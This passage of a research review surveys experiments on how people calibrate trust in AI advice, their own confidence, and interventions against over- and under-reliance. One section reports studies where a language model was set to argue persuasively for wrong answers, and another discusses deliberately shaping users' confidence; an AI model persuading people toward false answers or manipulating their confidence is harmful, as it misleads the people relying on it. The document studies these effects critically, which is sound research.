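After 50 trials, people could read an overconfident or underconfident AI as well as a standard one. People shown reversed confidence scores did worse than guessing at first, and 44% of them still hadn't learned the pattern by the end, meaning that they got no more than 60% of the last 20 judgements right, compared with fewer than 15% in the other three groups.

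Li and Steyvers model the learning with two numbers per person. If c is the AI's displayed confidence and v is the chance the person gives it of being right, then

log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c).

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers every estimate, and w is how much the person takes the score into account. After each trial, both numbers move in proportion to the person's error, g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

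new b = b + α × (g − v)
new w = w + α′ × (g − v) × log-odds(c).

The learning rates α and α′ differ from person to person, and also depend on whether the AI was right or wrong.

On average, people started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they took a score of 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right. Suppose the overconfident AI makes a mistake with a score of 90%. Someone with these starting values would have given the AI an 89% chance of being right, so the error is −0.89. That group's learning rate for baseline trust after a mistake is 0.46, so b drops to 0.19, and a score of 50% now means a 55% chance. With the group's average values, a score of 60% from this AI meant a 71% chance at the start and about 32% after 50 trials.

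The people who failed to learn the reversed pattern ended up more or less ignoring the scores, with a final w of 0.01. Those who learned the pattern ended at −2.15. Ignoring a misleading signal seems to be easier than using it in reverse.

This is strong evidence that people can learn which of an AI's answers to believe. It doesn't show that their overall confidence in the AI follows its accuracy, because the AI's accuracy never changed. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because people had no opinion of their own to defend and only had to judge the AI.

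Without feedback, people learn far less about an AI's confidence scores. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI noticed that its scores were too low, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high. Most thought the scores were about right.

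In a second experiment, the researchers gave another 126 people feedback and also told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. This time, about three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI described it correctly, though it is unclear how much the feedback contributed and how much being told did. They also trusted the AI's predictions less than people in the first experiment did, rating their trust at 4.4 instead of 5.2 for the overconfident AI and 4.4 instead of 5.0 for the underconfident one. People wrongly took inaccurate confidence scores as a sign of worse predictions, even though an underconfident AI is right more often than its scores suggest.

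### Assistants that are always wrong

A chatbot can argue for its answers, unlike the aids and scores in these experiments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments in which researchers chose an answer and used a language model to try to persuade people to accept it.

In the first three, psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 and answered them again. The instructions called it "an advisor" that might not always be correct and, for these conversations, didn't say it was an AI. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the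 assistant always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then adopted its answer.

| Student's confidence in the fifth answer | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful assistant so far | Unhelpful assistant so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (about 20%) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low (about 20%) | No | 90% | 89% |
| High (about 95%) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High (about 95%) | No | 38% | 48% |

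Without feedback, students followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. With feedback, they quickly began to follow the unhelpful assistant much less. In the experiment with low-confidence final questions, students who disagreed with the unhelpful assistant adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate rose to 61% in the fifth because that conversation was about the question they were least sure of.

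The high-confidence questions are the clearest test of over-reliance, because the students were always right at first and the assistant was always wrong. Even with feedback, about one in five students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. When students had low confidence, the assistant was right in about half of the fifth conversations, so not everyone who followed it was over-relying.

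The switching rates of 61% and 21% exaggerate how much high confidence protected students from the unhelpful assistant. On this scale, students with 0% confidence had no idea of the answer, and Jones and colleagues assume that such a student would switch half the time by chance. On that assumption, about 40% of the low-confidence students would have switched anyway, compared with 3% of the high-confidence ones. The unhelpful assistant therefore added about 21 points to the low-confidence group's rate and 18 to the high-confidence group's. Much of the difference between the groups comes from unsure students having little reason to keep their answer.

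Whether students should have stopped listening after four mistakes depends on how accurate they first believed the assistant to be, and how firmly. Someone who thought every level of accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely should now give it about a 17% chance of being right. Someone who expected 80% accuracy, as firmly as if they had already seen ten of its answers, should still give it 57%. This person would have about the same chance of being right by following the assistant as by relying on their own near-guess.

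People seem to start with a high opinion of chatbots. In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which. When they disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, they adopted the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin by trusting language models and lose that trust when they see mistakes, instead of building it up over time.

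The evidence that people lose trust is solid, but the evidence that they don't gain it is weaker. With a consistently helpful model, adoption rose from 83% in the first conversations to 90% in the last, which could easily be chance. But the model was right in most of the first conversations and only half of the last. In a fairer comparison, where each set had about as many right as wrong positions, adoption rose from 74% to 90%, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

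The students' ratings also differed from their behaviour, but in the opposite way to the experiment with coloured squares in which people answered before seeing the advice. In that experiment, trust ratings stayed flat while reliance showed signs of changing. Students who had received feedback rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one, and correctly reported that the unhelpful one was often wrong, yet they had still followed it 61% of the time. Even without feedback, students in one experiment judged that the helpful assistant had made fewer mistakes, although they had followed both equally often. A lack of change in ratings or behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence that people have learned nothing.

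### How people judge their own results

People using an AI must also judge how well they are doing. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. They had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

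On average, participants working with AI got about 13 problems right, roughly 3 more than people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study. But they estimated that they had got about 17 right, a calibration error of +20 points.

The study leaves some doubt about how much ChatGPT contributed to the overestimation, because people often overestimate themselves without any help. Fernandes and colleagues therefore included a group working without AI in a second study of 452 people, and they report the same pattern. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the researchers promised participants extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so indifference is unlikely to explain the error.

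The size of the error depends on the model. With a model that gets almost every such problem right, the same estimate of 17 could be too low. With other models too, people's estimates wouldn't necessarily follow what they and the AI achieve together.

People who scored higher on a questionnaire about technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. The Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves the most, had appeared in the earlier study without AI but disappeared when people used ChatGPT. Koch (2026) suggests in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that AI gives everyone similarly good-looking answers, and that people judge themselves more by those answers than by what they understand.

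An average error of 4 points doesn't show whether people knew which of their answers were wrong. Suppose Carla and Dev each get 13 of the 20 problems right. Carla says she is 85% sure of every answer. Dev says 95% for each of his 13 right answers and about 66% for each of his 7 wrong ones. Both average 85%, so both expect a score of 17. But Dev could find all his mistakes by rechecking the 7 answers he was less sure of, while Carla would have to recheck all 20.

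If someone told Carla and Dev that they were each overconfident by 20 points, Carla could lower every rating to 65%. She would then be perfectly calibrated but still unable to tell which of her answers were wrong. Dev has good metacognitive sensitivity but is too confident overall, which is much easier to correct.

The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments had both problems even before they talked to an assistant. They got about half of the questions right. Of the answers they rated at 90% confidence or more, 45% were wrong, so they were right only slightly more often when very confident than they were overall. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, so these results are worse than they would be on an ordinary quiz.

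Talking to the assistant then raised their confidence without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, confidence in the answer to the fifth question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Confidence was likely to rise somewhat anyway, because these were the questions each student had been least sure of. But average confidence across all 30 questions was about 65%, so a drift back towards the average can't explain the whole rise.

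Good-sounding explanations may be part of the cause. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations from a language model made 301 people more confident in its answers but no better at telling which were right.

In the two later Dalhousie experiments, self-confidence did not detectably change over 300 trials, with or without feedback. This may be appropriate, though it seems to be the opposite problem, because the question was about people's own ability to do the task. There is little reason to think that their ability to compare colours changed much, even though their results with the aid did. Their self-confidence could still have been too high or too low throughout.

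### What has to be in place

Confidence followed accuracy best when people learned the right answer immediately and the AI behaved consistently from the start. This was true of people learning to read an AI's confidence scores, and of students who found out after each conversation that the assistant had been wrong. Confidence most clearly failed to follow accuracy when people had no feedback and could judge the AI only by whether it agreed with them or argued well.

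Trust in the colour-judging aid didn't follow its accuracy even when people saw every right answer, so feedback is evidently not enough. Either the aid's accuracy changed too gradually for people to notice, or their first impression was too strong to change. An experiment could test these explanations by giving two groups 100 trials with a perfect aid and then lowering its accuracy to 50%, suddenly for one group and in small steps for the other. If trust fell promptly only after the sudden drop, the problem would be that people don't notice gradual changes. If trust hardly fell in either group, first impressions would be the better explanation.

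To match their self-confidence to their own accuracy, people need feedback on an answer they give before seeing the AI's, but chatbots rarely ask for one. As in the chess experiment, people who learn only whether the final answer was right don't find out how they would have done without the AI.

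## Whether changing people's confidence reduces over-reliance

If people knew better how often their own answers are right, they might follow an AI's mistakes less often. Changing their confidence in this way also tests whether confidence causes reliance or merely accompanies it, which most of the evidence for the confidence-gap rule doesn't settle. A clean test would change a randomly chosen group's confidence and nothing else, but few experiments do this.

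### Feedback on one's own confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, had people predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. On each of 20 practice questions, participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, then saw the right answer and a label such as "over-confident" (sure but wrong) or "under-confident" (unsure but right). A chart at the end compared their confidence with their accuracy. They then answered 20 new questions with an AI that showed its confidence and was right on 15 of them. The researchers compared these 57 people with 60 others who had only demonstration questions to get used to the task.

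They measured calibration by sorting each person's answers into bands of similar confidence. They took the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, then averaged these differences, weighting each band by its number of answers. With this *expected calibration error*, underconfidence in one band doesn't cancel out overconfidence in another. Someone who is right on 8 of 10 answers given at 60% confidence, and on 7 of 10 given at 90%, has an average confidence and accuracy of 75%, but an expected calibration error of 20 points.

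The practice session improved people's calibration. It also lowered under-reliance and made people more accurate, both before and after they saw the AI's advice. It had no detectable effect on over-reliance, but the AI made only five mistakes per person, so a change would have been harder to detect.

The drop in under-reliance is weaker evidence than it looks. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI got the question right, so the rate falls when people's first answers improve, even if they treat the advice as before. First answers did improve, to 78% right, above the AI's 75%. On questions where people first disagreed with the AI, final accuracy didn't detectably differ between the groups. Perhaps the 20 practice questions with answers taught people to predict incomes. A fairer comparison group would get the same practice questions and answers, but no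 labels or charts about confidence.

One result does suggest that people used confidence differently after the session. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. This works well only when the AI's displayed confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Of the 20 questions the researchers chose, the AI was right with high confidence on nine and wrong with low confidence on four, so its confidence score was helpful on those 13 and misleading on the other seven. People who had done the session made fewer errors when the score was helpful and more when it was misleading.

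In an earlier experiment with 241 people and no AI, the researchers had compared this feedback with two other methods. Asking people why their answer might be wrong also improved calibration, but people found it more demanding. Asking them to bet up to ten coins on each answer did not detectably improve it, and the rules of the bet may be why. People won their stake if they were right and lost it if they were wrong, so someone with a chance p of being right could expect to gain

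stake × (2p − 1).

Anyone more than 50% sure therefore earned the most, on average, by betting all ten coins, so they had no reason to work out whether they were 60% or 90% sure. All three methods also made people more accurate than a group that used none of them, so again confidence wasn't the only thing that changed.

### When feedback isn't enough

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, gave similar feedback to all 159 participants and found much less benefit. The 53 who then worked without an AI were right on 62% of the practice questions and 60% of the next 20, and their expected calibration error stayed at 19 points. The number who were overconfident by more than five points went from 42 during practice to 44 afterwards. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so people might have done even worse without it, but telling people that they are overconfident doesn't guarantee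 that they become less so.

The other participants had help from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 questions. Half of them gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. For the other half, the type of help depended on their results in the practice session. Most of these people were overconfident and had higher confidence than the AI, so they saw its answer immediately when its displayed confidence was high, but had to answer first when that confidence was low. The table covers the overconfident people in each group. Its last three rows are calculated from the published rates.

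| | Always answered first | Tailored help |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 86% | 76% |
| Under-reliance | 11% | 18% |
| Errors on the 5 questions the AI got wrong | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Errors on the 15 questions the AI got right | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Total errors out of 20 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

A common objection to interventions against over-reliance is that they also make people reject good advice. These figures show how that can cost more than it saves. Tailored help came with a ten-point drop in over-reliance and only a seven-point rise in under-reliance, yet people made more errors, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. (The differences in both rates could be chance.)

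Both groups with an AI were more accurate (70% and 67%) than the group without one (60%). People who always answered first were also much better calibrated after seeing the advice, with an error of 9 points instead of 16, but this improvement seems to have come from the AI's own calibration. The researchers had chosen questions on which the AI's displayed confidence matched its accuracy, so anyone who copied its answers and its confidence would have looked well calibrated, scored 75% and repeated all five of its mistakes. The overconfident people in this group ended up agreeing with the AI on 88% of questions.

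Cau and Spano also measured two thinking styles. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view, were more accurate and under-relied less. They may also have over-relied more, though the evidence for that is borderline (p = 0.053). They seem to have been more open to the AI's advice whether or not it was good. People who enjoy demanding thinking believed they had done better than others did, but they hadn't. The experiment only compared people who already differed in these traits, so we can't tell whether encouraging open-mindedness would have the same effects.

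### Raising or lowering confidence on purpose

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) propose lowering people's self-confidence when the AI is right and raising it when the AI is wrong. They estimate that this could improve joint performance by nearly 50%, but they didn't test it. In their experiment, 121 people read summaries of companies' earnings calls, predicted whether each share price would rise or fall, and then saw an AI's prediction. The researchers split the 2,420 decisions at the median level of self-confidence and compared how often, in each half, people adopted the AI's prediction after first disagreeing with it.

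| AI's prediction | Adopted when self-confidence was low | Adopted when self-confidence was high |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 41.2% | 27.9% |
| Wrong | 43.2% | 20.9% |

The estimate of nearly 50% comes from the first row, since 41.2 is about 48% more than 27.9. It applies to how often people accept good advice when they disagree with the AI, and their accuracy would rise by much less. It also assumes that the AI's errors can be detected, and a system that could detect them could correct the AI's answers instead.

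Without that knowledge, a designer could only lower confidence across the board. If the differences in the table were entirely due to self-confidence, this would raise the acceptance of right answers by 13.3 points and of wrong ones by 22.3. When the AI is right in a share q of disagreements, accuracy in those disagreements would change by

13.3 × q − 22.3 × (1 − q) points.

Making people less sure of themselves would do more good than harm only if the AI is right in more than about 63% of the cases where they disagree with it.

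Takayanagi and colleagues did have a way of changing confidence at random. They wrote each summary in positive, neutral and negative language while keeping the facts the same, and people were surer of their predictions after reading an emotional version than a neutral one. They don't report whether the wording changed how often people accepted the AI's advice, which would have been a better test of whether self-confidence affects reliance. That test would still be flawed, because a positive summary may make an AI's negative prediction harder to believe. Using the method in practice would also mean making investors surer of themselves without giving them any new facts.

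### Self-confidence that moves towards the AI's

An AI can change people's self-confidence without anyone intending it. In the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, 270 people answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its questions and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. While people worked with it, their own average confidence moved towards the AI's, much as partners' stakes converged in the joystick task. When they worked alone again, their confidence moved part of the way back but stayed closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

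Half of the participants learned the right answer after every question. The shift was smaller for them, and it was no longer detectable once the AI was gone. Among participants who got no feedback, about three-quarters of the shift remained after the AI was gone. The AI's role made no detectable difference, whether it gave advice, acted as an equal partner or made the decision while the person watched.

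Every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence, so some of the shift in people's confidence may have had causes other than the AI. Most people started out less sure than the AI, and they may have grown surer just from getting used to the task. The researchers point out that some people who started above the AI's level came down, but unusually high ratings tend to fall anyway. A better test would give different people AIs that display different levels of confidence.

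Whether moving towards the AI improves a person's calibration depends on where they start. The examples in this table are invented. In each one, the person moves halfway towards an AI that displays 80%. The last column shows how many participants were in each position while working with the AI.

| Starting position | Accuracy | Self-confidence before and after | Calibration error before and after | Participants |
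|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, surer than the AI | 64% | 90 → 85 | +26 → +21 | 25 |
| Overconfident, less sure than the AI | 64% | 70 → 75 | +6 → +11 | 201 |
| Underconfident, surer than the AI | 95% | 88 → 84 | −7 → −11 | 0 |
| Underconfident, less sure than the AI | 70% | 60 → 70 | −10 → 0 | 44 |

Alignment therefore tended to harm calibration for about three-quarters of the participants, who were already overconfident but less confident than the AI. It can also overshoot. In the last row, someone whose confidence moved all the way to 80 would become overconfident by 10 points.

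Among the 90 people who received advice from the AI, those with worse calibration under-relied more and gave less accurate final answers, but they over-relied less. Li and colleagues suggest that greater self-confidence made people stick to their own answers. If so, an AI that displays high confidence can make people more likely to reject its advice, whether that advice is right or wrong.

Ma and colleagues had found the opposite for over-reliance. In their first experiment, with 94 people, poor calibration went with more over-reliance as well as more under-reliance. Differences in scoring probably explain at least part of the conflict. Li and colleagues counted over-reliance only when someone gave up a right answer. Ma and colleagues counted it more broadly, so people who were bad at the task would score high on both.

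### Support that depends on current trust

Some systems adjust their support from one question to the next. In principle, such a system estimates how much the person trusts the AI, compares this with how likely the AI is to be right, and changes what the person sees. It might show more reasons to believe the AI to someone who trusts it too little, or a warning to someone who trusts it too much.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built an early version for a simulated military search. Before each building was searched, a robot recommended light or heavy armour. The system estimated trust from whether the person followed the recommendation, and mental workload from how long they took to respond. It then chose how much of the robot's information to display, because more information can raise trust but also takes more effort to read.

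With invented numbers, the estimate works as follows. Suppose that people follow the robot 95% of the time when their trust is high and 60% of the time when it is low, and that both are equally likely at the start. If someone rejects a recommendation, the chance that their trust is high falls to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 11%.

If people follow the robot's recommendation, the chance rises only to 61%, since most people follow the robot anyway. In the full model, trust can also change between recommendations. Akash and colleagues compared three rules for adapting the display with an aid that never adapted, and concluded that adapting it can improve performance. But because the model estimates trust from whether people follow the robot, it could misclassify self-confidence as distrust, and the aid would then display information people don't need.

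Srinivasan and Thomason avoided this problem by asking people to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. If the rating was below 5, the AI's next recommendation came with an explanation supporting it. If the rating was above 8, the recommendation came with reasons it might be wrong. They tested lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Without any intervention, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

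In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI, but in one they used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group:

| When people first disagreed with the AI | No adaptation | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

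Accuracy rose, so the explanations did not just replace one kind of error with the other. However, these figures leave out questions on which people agreed with the AI or had moderate trust, so the gain over a whole session would be smaller. The same is true of the main results from the simulated AI, which were up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy. Earlier explanations can also change who has low or high trust later, so the moments of low or high trust may differ between the two groups.

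Explanations helped less when people saw them on every question than when they saw them only at moments of low or high trust. This suggests that timing matters, but no group saw the same number of explanations at random moments, so we can't tell whether the timing helped or whether people kept reading the explanations because they were rare. In another experiment, a ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance without any explanation, so some over-reliance may come from haste.

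These results don't show that changing trust changes reliance. The explanations and pauses changed what people did at a given level of trust, and the trust ratings only determined when to use them. The cut-offs also didn't depend on the AI's accuracy, although a rating of 9 is reasonable for an AI that is almost always right.

### A classifier that asks for help

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-labelling system that did take the AI's likely accuracy into account. An image classifier labelled 50 pictures of animals and vehicles, and the system prompted the person for help when the classifier's confidence was low. The person had five seconds to decide whether to label the picture themselves. They then saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their trust in it.

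The researchers report that the system raised trust by about 40% and team performance by 5%. They compared it with a second classifier that was also right 80% of the time and also adapted its requests for help, but whose confidence scores predicted its mistakes less well. In the first round of eight people, team accuracy was 95% with the system and 90% with the second classifier, and trust was 34% higher with the system. In a second round with eight more people, trust was 52% higher. Since both versions adapted to the person, the gains came from more accurate confidence scores. No group worked without the adaptive part, so we can't tell whether it helped.

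The way the classifier requested help could even have encouraged over-reliance. In the first round, each time someone ignored a request, the classifier lowered the confidence level below which it would ask again. A person who ignored requests because they trusted the classifier too much would therefore have received fewer of them.

Raising trust in an AI is a success only if the AI deserves it. The two classifiers were equally good at labelling pictures, but the one with better confidence scores deserved more trust as a partner because it was better at flagging labels that were likely to be wrong. People's behaviour is stronger evidence of this than their ratings. In the first round, people working with that classifier let an average of 2.4 errors through instead of 4.8, and took over unnecessarily 4.1 times instead of 9.4. Better information about which labels to check reduced both problems,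 whereas making people more or less trusting in general would probably have reduced one and worsened the other.

All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also worked, and all had experience with AI. The researchers had chosen clear pictures of single objects, so the participants could probably have labelled nearly all of them correctly without help. A better classifier helped them mainly by reducing the number of pictures they had to label themselves.
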